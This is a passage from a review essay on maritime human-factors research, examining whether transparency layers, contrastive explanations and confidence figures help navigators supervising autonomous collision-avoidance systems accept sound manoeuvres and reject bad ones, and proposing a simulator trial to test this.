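Madsen and colleagues, including van de Merwe, tested another set of layers in a 2025 paper on decision transparency. Nautical students and licensed navigators used a ship simulator in which labels, diagrams and simulations showed different aspects of the system's operation. Madsen's slides *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* describe layers based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

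The researchers measured awareness with Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique. An experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, hides the screens and asks questions. In the encounter described at the beginning, a level 1 question could be what course the other ship is on, a level 2 question what the rules require of each ship, and a level 3 question how close the ships will pass. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

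This is a sounder measure than asking people how well they understood, but participants have to answer from memory, which is a drawback when testing displays. Navigators do not need to memorise a CPA that is always on the screen, so a good display could leave some scores unchanged, or even lower them, without making anyone less safe.

Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness by showing how the encounter would develop. Madsen's slides also describe the system's projection as "most important" and list improved level 3 awareness as a finding. But the layers did not improve all three levels of awareness equally.

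This preference fits the wish of navigators in Storfjorden and at Chalmers to project an encounter forward in time. Van de Merwe's first layer also begins with the future by showing the planned track.

A projection, however, depends on assumptions more than anything else on the screen does. It shows where the other ships will be if the system has tracked them and predicted their behaviour correctly. A clear animation can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. If the projection had shown the ferry in scenario 5 in Storfjorden holding its course, as the rules required, a supervisor who studied only that layer would have had little reason to look at the ferry again.

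### Leaving the decision to the system

Madsen and colleagues also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. On a supervised ship, this would mean letting a manoeuvre go ahead without judging it oneself. A supervisor who has checked the manoeuvre carefully might still look passive, because approving it and ignoring it can lead to the same result when the autopilot follows the planned route by default.

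Passivity can improve a supervisor's record when the proposed manoeuvre is sound, as it would have in scenario 5. Madsen's slides mention refraining from intervention and better performance with transparency layers. If performance improved because navigators left sound manoeuvres alone, passivity may have contributed. But passivity would be dangerous if the manoeuvre were poor, so a trial needs separate scores for sensitivity and specificity.

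The finding is still awkward for the idea of layers. The University of South-Eastern Norway presents transparency as a remedy for the complacency and boredom that people are prone to when monitoring automation. A display that looks complete may encourage the same complacency. If it marks the dangerous ship, identifies the type of encounter and shows every ship passing clear, the supervisor may check that the picture is internally consistent instead of comparing it with the radar or the view from the bridge.

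Seafarers have similar worries. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students about a collision-avoidance assistant. One respondent feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. These are predictions, since the respondents saw only still images, in which the assistant was always right.

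The survey's procedure suggests a possible countermeasure. Jirak and colleagues showed respondents the traffic alone, asked what they noticed and would do, and only then showed the assistant's output. A ship's display could similarly hold back the proposal for a few seconds while the supervisor forms a view. If the supervisor entered a rough plan, such as "hold course", the system would also have the foil for a contrastive explanation. This would suit a backup operator who has been following the traffic, but a standby operator with a minute left probably would not have time for it.

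### How far the two experiments disagree

The 2024 paper concludes that transparency improves situation awareness, while the 2025 paper concludes that it does not do so uniformly. These findings are closer than they sound, because the 2024 results were not uniform either. Transparency cancelled the effect of complex traffic only at level 2. Both papers found some benefit, but each also found a drawback, which was extra time in one and passivity in the other.

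The tasks may explain part of the remaining difference between the two experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked navigators to interpret a system, which naturally leads them to study whatever the display shows about its reasoning. Participants who must also handle an encounter have to divide their attention, and may notice less of the present traffic if they concentrate on a projection. The 2024 experiment was also unlikely to detect passive decision-making, because this can appear only when participants have decisions to make.

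The displays also differed. Van de Merwe's layers follow the steps the system works through, while Madsen's follow the awareness the navigator should have. Much of the content could be the same, but a simulation of the coming minutes looks different from a static track with labels. An attractive projection could improve level 3 awareness without improving level 1.

In the 2024 experiment, level 2 awareness included understanding the system's reasoning, which the more transparent displays stated explicitly. A simulator freeze tests what navigators remember after the screens disappear, so a display can less easily produce a high score just by containing the answer.

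The task and the measure seem likelier than the displays to explain the different results, but the experiments differed in all three, as well as in their participants. A new experiment could separate these causes by putting van de Merwe's displays into a moving encounter with a deadline, including some poor manoeuvres, and freezing the simulation in only half of the runs. The other runs would show what navigators decide without interruption.

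### Where a comparison of alternatives belongs

Jose and colleagues' interface adds contrastive text to layers like these. They place the comparison in the action-planning stage, where the system selects one manoeuvre from several. Van de Merwe's first layer shows only the selected manoeuvre, whereas a contrastive explanation also includes one that the system rejected.

The reason for the rejection, however, usually comes from the stage before, the system's analysis. An explanation that gives two CPA distances or cites the crossing rule takes one item from that analysis and puts it beside the decision. This could save the supervisor from searching the whole second layer for it, but would presumably still add some of the delay that comes with showing reasoning.

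The four supervisors in the opening encounter show where a comparison would add to the layers. The one who wanted to hold course would find the answer in the second layer, which marks the other ship in red and could give its CPA of 0.2 miles. The one who wanted to turn to port could infer the answer from the head-on label by remembering that the other ship must turn too. But the marking that shows room to manoeuvre might mislead this supervisor, since the water to port is open.

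The other two supervisors would get little help, because the layers do not show that slowing down would leave the gap unchanged or that a 10-degree turn would make it smaller. They would have to work out the geometry themselves or try the manoeuvre on the radar. A comparison is therefore most useful for alternatives whose outcome supervisors cannot see in the traffic picture. It is less useful for the nominal route, which Jose and colleagues' interface always includes.

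Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive framework that keeps the two kinds of information separate. Based on the risk and the operator's state, their system would choose whether to show an overview, a rationale, the uncertainty, alternative actions or an explanation for an emergency takeover. A supervisor could then see an alternative without opening the full rationale.

A comparison cannot replace the detection layer. When Telemetron's radar tracking split one tugboat into two tracks, a display of every detected object would have shown two targets where a person looking out saw one tug.

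The 2024 design could show whether navigators decide faster with a comparison than with a full layer of reasoning. One group would see the system's decision with the whole analysis, and another would see it with a single sentence about the alternative they had in mind. Researchers would time how long both groups took to decide and include manoeuvres that deserved rejection, to see whether the shorter text saves time and whether it causes navigators to miss more errors.

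## Do explanations change whether navigators follow the system?

Nobody has yet shown that explanations help navigators accept a system's good manoeuvres and reject its bad ones. In the closest experiment, students steered a simulated ship with advice that was sometimes wrong. Showing them how confident the system was did not measurably change how often they followed the advice or how far apart the ships passed. Other maritime studies measured trust, which only partly predicts what people do. Experiments on other tasks suggest that explanations make people accept more good advice without helping them reject more bad advice.

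### Accepting more is not enough

A supervisor's reliance on a system is calibrated if they accept its sound proposals and override its bad ones. An explanation improves calibration if it widens the gap between the rates at which the supervisor accepts sound and bad proposals. This gap equals sensitivity plus specificity, minus one.

An explanation that raises acceptance of good and bad proposals equally only makes the supervisor more compliant. Suppose 10 of 200 proposals are bad, and an explanation makes a supervisor 10 percentage points more likely to accept any proposal. The supervisor would then make 19 fewer needless takeovers and accept one more bad manoeuvre. This reduces total harm only if a bad manoeuvre does less than 19 times as much harm as a needless takeover.

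### A convincing reason for the wrong turn

In the encounter described at the beginning, the system assumes that the other ship will keep heading south. Suppose the other navigator, like the supervisor, expects the ships to pass right side to right side, and has just turned 15 degrees to port to widen the gap. If the system's tracking does not yet show this turn, its explanation will still say that a 30-degree turn to starboard increases the CPA from 0.2 miles to 0.7. But holding course would now give a CPA of about 0.7 miles, and the turn to starboard would reduce it to about 0.2. The supervisor would be right to want to hold course, but might accept the system's turn because of the explanation.

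The explanation is persuasive because it addresses the supervisor's objection. Its figures also match the map on the screen, which looks like confirmation even though both come from the same outdated track.

People readily mistake such agreement for evidence that the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments agree still made participants follow the advice more often, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

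Some participants also received written explanations, and these too made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Decisions still became more accurate overall, as one would expect when most of the advice is right.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability. A ship's display could similarly warn the supervisor when the radar track differs from the course reported by the other ship's transmitter. In the example, such a warning might reveal the port turn before the radar track did.

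### Advice with a confidence figure

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tested a collision-avoidance aid called Caskade in *When Transparency Fails* (2022) and described the experiment more fully in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025). The participants were 56 psychology students working on their own computers. In each of 40 encounters with one other ship, Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course, and they then had a few seconds to choose. Half of the students also saw Caskade's confidence in its advice as a percentage. Eight of Caskade's 32 recommendations to turn were wrong.

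Students who saw the confidence figure followed 75.3% of the recommendations to turn, compared with 72.2% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Passing distances were also similar. When the advice was bad, students who saw the figure followed it more often (60.6% against 51.3%). This difference was not statistically significant either, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of 26, so the experiment does not rule out that the figure made students noticeably more likely to accept bad advice.

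The percentage was unlikely to help. It ranged only from 65% to 80%, although Caskade's advice to turn was right in all of the easy encounters and 58% of the hard ones. Even an accurate figure of 58% would not have given a student reason to reject the advice, because it was more likely to be right than wrong. Only someone who could judge the encounter independently would have had reason to override the advice, and a percentage contains nothing they could check.

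Averaged over both groups, students followed the advice in 80.6% of easy encounters and 64.3% of hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from feedback that the aid was less reliable in hard encounters. The program gave them a score after each encounter, which a supervisor at sea would not get.

The 2022 paper reports that following Caskade led to safer passing distances, and students who complied more often did pass further from the other ship on average. But in the fuller account, students who followed bad advice passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship on the screen, while those who rejected it passed at about 21, so following it was apparently safer. This may be because Pharmer and colleagues also considered efficiency and the COLREGs when they decided which advice was bad, or the published table may contain an error. Either way, accepting "bad" advice in this experiment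 did not necessarily mean making a dangerous turn.

### Confidence figures and fuller reasons

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence information more thoroughly. Their 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles in each, the same kind of task as in the experiments on explanations on request. The computer's recommendation was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60%. All the students used both a basic display and a detailed one that showed how the computer compared the vehicles.

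The table gives the results of both experiments. The figures for the basic and detailed displays come from students who saw no confidence information.

| Experiment and display | Accepted sound advice | Accepted bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues, no confidence figure | 74.5% | 51.3% | 23 points |
| Pharmer and colleagues, confidence figure | 76.2% | 60.6% | 16 points |
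| Tatasciore and colleagues, basic display | 85% | 28% | 57 points |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, detailed display | 91% | 27% | 64 points |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, "somewhat confident" | 87% | 26% | 61 points |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, "highly confident" | 91% | 36% | 55 points |

Students accepted more of the computer's advice, both sound and bad, when it was labelled high-confidence. Overall, students who saw the confidence labels did no better than those who did not.

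The detailed display is the closest of these to a contrastive explanation. It widened the gap, but only because students accepted more sound advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the bad recommendations, although the display contained evidence of the computer's mistakes. The display also shortened decisions by about a second.

Pharmer and colleagues suggest that future experiments could show simple comparisons of the passing distances for different manoeuvres. Jose and colleagues' method produces such a comparison whenever collision risk is the deciding factor.

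### Explaining the system before the voyage

In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand that Caskade considered passing distance, deviation from the planned course and the COLREGs, but not how it combined them. Caskade weighed the three factors equally, and the COLREGs favoured turning right.

The researchers compared the results with those for an earlier version of the aid, reported in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020). Compliance with correct advice to turn left rose from 48% to 61%, and compliance with bad advice fell from 85% to 68%. If the explanation caused both changes, it helped navigators match their compliance to the quality of the advice, which a supervisor needs to do.

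The comparison is weak because the students were in separate experiments and the researchers had changed the aid's algorithm as well as its instructions. The 2025 paper also gives two figures for the earlier compliance with left-turn advice, 48% and 63%, perhaps because the 2020 paper included two experiments. The new result is no improvement on the 63% figure. The idea is still worth testing properly, because an explanation given in training uses none of the minute a supervisor has to decide.

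### An assistant that was never wrong

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* surveyed seafarers and nautical students about two traffic situations, one with a clear answer under the rules and a more ambiguous one with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. The assistant displayed its decision along with scores for how important speed and rudder had been, but the scores did not show what was wrong with another manoeuvre.

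Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents trusted the assistant almost equally after both situations (p = 0.936). They seldom changed their intended action after seeing its output, and their median agreement that they had done so was 2 out of 5.

This could mean that they judged independently or that they ignored the explanation. The survey cannot show which, because the respondents and the assistant were both generally right, so the respondents had little reason to change their minds. A test of calibration would have to include wrong advice and count how often respondents rejected it. The still images also removed the pressure of approaching traffic, and nobody saw the assistant's decision without the explanation.

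Answers to the eight questions about the explanation varied together less than researchers usually want. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this, was 0.63 for the first situation and 0.61 for the second, below the usual minimum of 0.7, while it was above 0.9 for the questions about trust. Further analysis suggested that the eight questions measured three different things, so their average is hard to interpret.

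Jirak and colleagues also reversed the scoring of two statements because respondents tended to answer them in the opposite direction from the others. One was "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant," so respondents who would not override it scored higher. A measure of calibrated reliance should give these respondents a lower score, because the system might be wrong.

The written comments are more informative. Besides over-reliance and loss of skill, respondents worried about failed sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, and traffic in which one encounter leads to another. These concerns point to cases the survey left out, in which the system receives wrong input and the navigator no longer notices.

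### How trust moved during a turn

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing whether people comply. In the Caskade experiments, the correlation between trust and compliance ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so trust accounted for about 20% to 45% of the variance in compliance.

Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, studied how trust changes during a manoeuvre. Twenty-six seafarers watched a 225-metre bulk carrier avoid a container ship approaching from starboard. The researchers told them the bulk carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was steering it according to a script. The group sizes are unclear because the article's table of experimental groups adds up to 40 people.

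Each seafarer saw four versions of the encounter. In three, the bulk carrier turned to starboard, either early, at the normal time or at the last moment. In the fourth, it turned to port at the normal time, contrary to the COLREGs. It avoided a collision every time. The seafarers received no explanations and could not intervene. After each run, they rated their trust on a seven-point scale for five stages, from the start of the voyage to the end of the manoeuvre.

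Song and colleagues analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model, a type of regression that allows for lasting differences between people. Trust rose slightly while the ship followed its route, fell when it chose and carried out a manoeuvre, and then partly recovered. Participants trusted the ship less when it turned to port than when it turned to starboard at the same time. They also trusted it less when it turned early or at the last minute, although the article gives a significance test only for the port-starboard comparison.

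The average trust ratings for the five stages were all between 3.62 and 3.94, although the article calls the fall in trust sharp. The manoeuvre, the stage and the seafarers' backgrounds together explained 34% of the variation in ratings. Allowing for individual differences raised this to 77%, so the ratings depended a good deal on the individual seafarer.

The pattern over the five stages also did not differ significantly between manoeuvres (p = 0.725). Trust seems to have dipped when the ship began to act, whether or not it was acting correctly. Well-calibrated trust should have fallen more during the port turn. But the seafarers rated every stage after the run, so knowing that the ship had turned the wrong way may have lowered their ratings of the earlier stages too.

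Song and colleagues then built a Bayesian network, a model that links variables through conditional probabilities. In it, trust at each stage depends on trust at the previous stage, and the direction and timing of the turn are included from the stage when the ship chooses its manoeuvre. For the avoidance stage, the network gave a 28% chance of high trust with a normally timed starboard turn and a 33% chance of low trust with a port turn. The seafarers' view of the system's competence had the greatest influence on whether final trust was high. The researchers derived most of the probabilities from the same ratings, so these results summarise the experiment's findings and do not independently confirm them.

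They recommend that systems explain unconventional manoeuvres, such as port turns, to maintain trust. But the seafarers were right to trust this port turn less. An explanation that restored their trust would have led them to trust the turn too much, unless the ship had a good reason to turn to port, such as shallow water to starboard.

Research on road vehicles has concentrated on similar measures. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed studies of autonomous cars for lessons that might apply to ships. Explanations improved understanding in every case and reduced anxiety in most. Lower anxiety helps a passenger, but it doesn't help a supervisor who is about to approve a dangerous turn.

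### The experiment still to run

Jose and colleagues call for trials that compare contrastive explanations with other kinds in realistic ship simulators or remote operations centres. Such trials would also need to include bad proposals from the system, a time limit and a display without explanations to test whether explanations improve decisions.

Each navigator could supervise encounters using three versions of the display, all showing the proposed track and an alternative. One version would have no text. Another would add a contrastive explanation, such as "Turning passes at 0.5 miles, slowing down at 0.38." The third would add an ordinary explanation of similar length, such as "Vessel crossing from starboard, so this ship must give way." Because the tracks would be the same, any difference in the results should come from the text. The researchers would rotate the versions so that every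 encounter appeared equally often with each.

The bad proposals should have different faults, because a contrastive explanation could help with some and do harm with others.

| Fault | Likely effect of a contrastive explanation |
|---|---|
| The planner accepts too small a passing distance | Helpful, because the supervisor can read the distance and object |
| The system has the wrong course for another ship | Possibly harmful, because both distances are wrong but look precise |
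| The system has missed a ship | Little help, because the comparison leaves that ship out |

If navigators without an explanation accept half of the bad proposals, a study would need about 170 judgements of bad proposals with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. The Storfjorden trials produced 28 in total. Forty-three navigators could provide enough if each judged four bad proposals per display. With an equal number of sound proposals, each would supervise 24 encounters, three times as many as in Storfjorden. This estimate is rough because several judgements by the same person are not independent.

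Making half of the proposals bad would also put navigators on their guard. A lower share would be more realistic, but the trial would need more navigators or more encounters.

The navigators should have to press a button to approve a proposal, so that the researchers can tell approval from passive decision-making. For each encounter, the researchers would record whether the navigator was right to approve or take over, how long the decision took, and how close the ships then came. They could use the distance between the ships to identify needless takeovers that created a new danger, as two did in Storfjorden.

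Half of the navigators could also state their own plan before seeing the proposal, which would provide the foil. Stating a plan might itself make them check more carefully. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people examined additional information more closely when the system made no recommendation, although the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The experimenters would therefore have to ask for a plan with all three displays to separate the effect of planning from that of the explanation.

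Contrastive explanations would be worth including if they widened the gap between how often navigators accept sound proposals and how often they accept bad ones, or if they helped navigators decide sooner without narrowing that gap. If they only made navigators accept more proposals of both kinds, a designer should leave them out, unless needless takeovers were a greater danger than accepting bad proposals in the waters where the ship sails.
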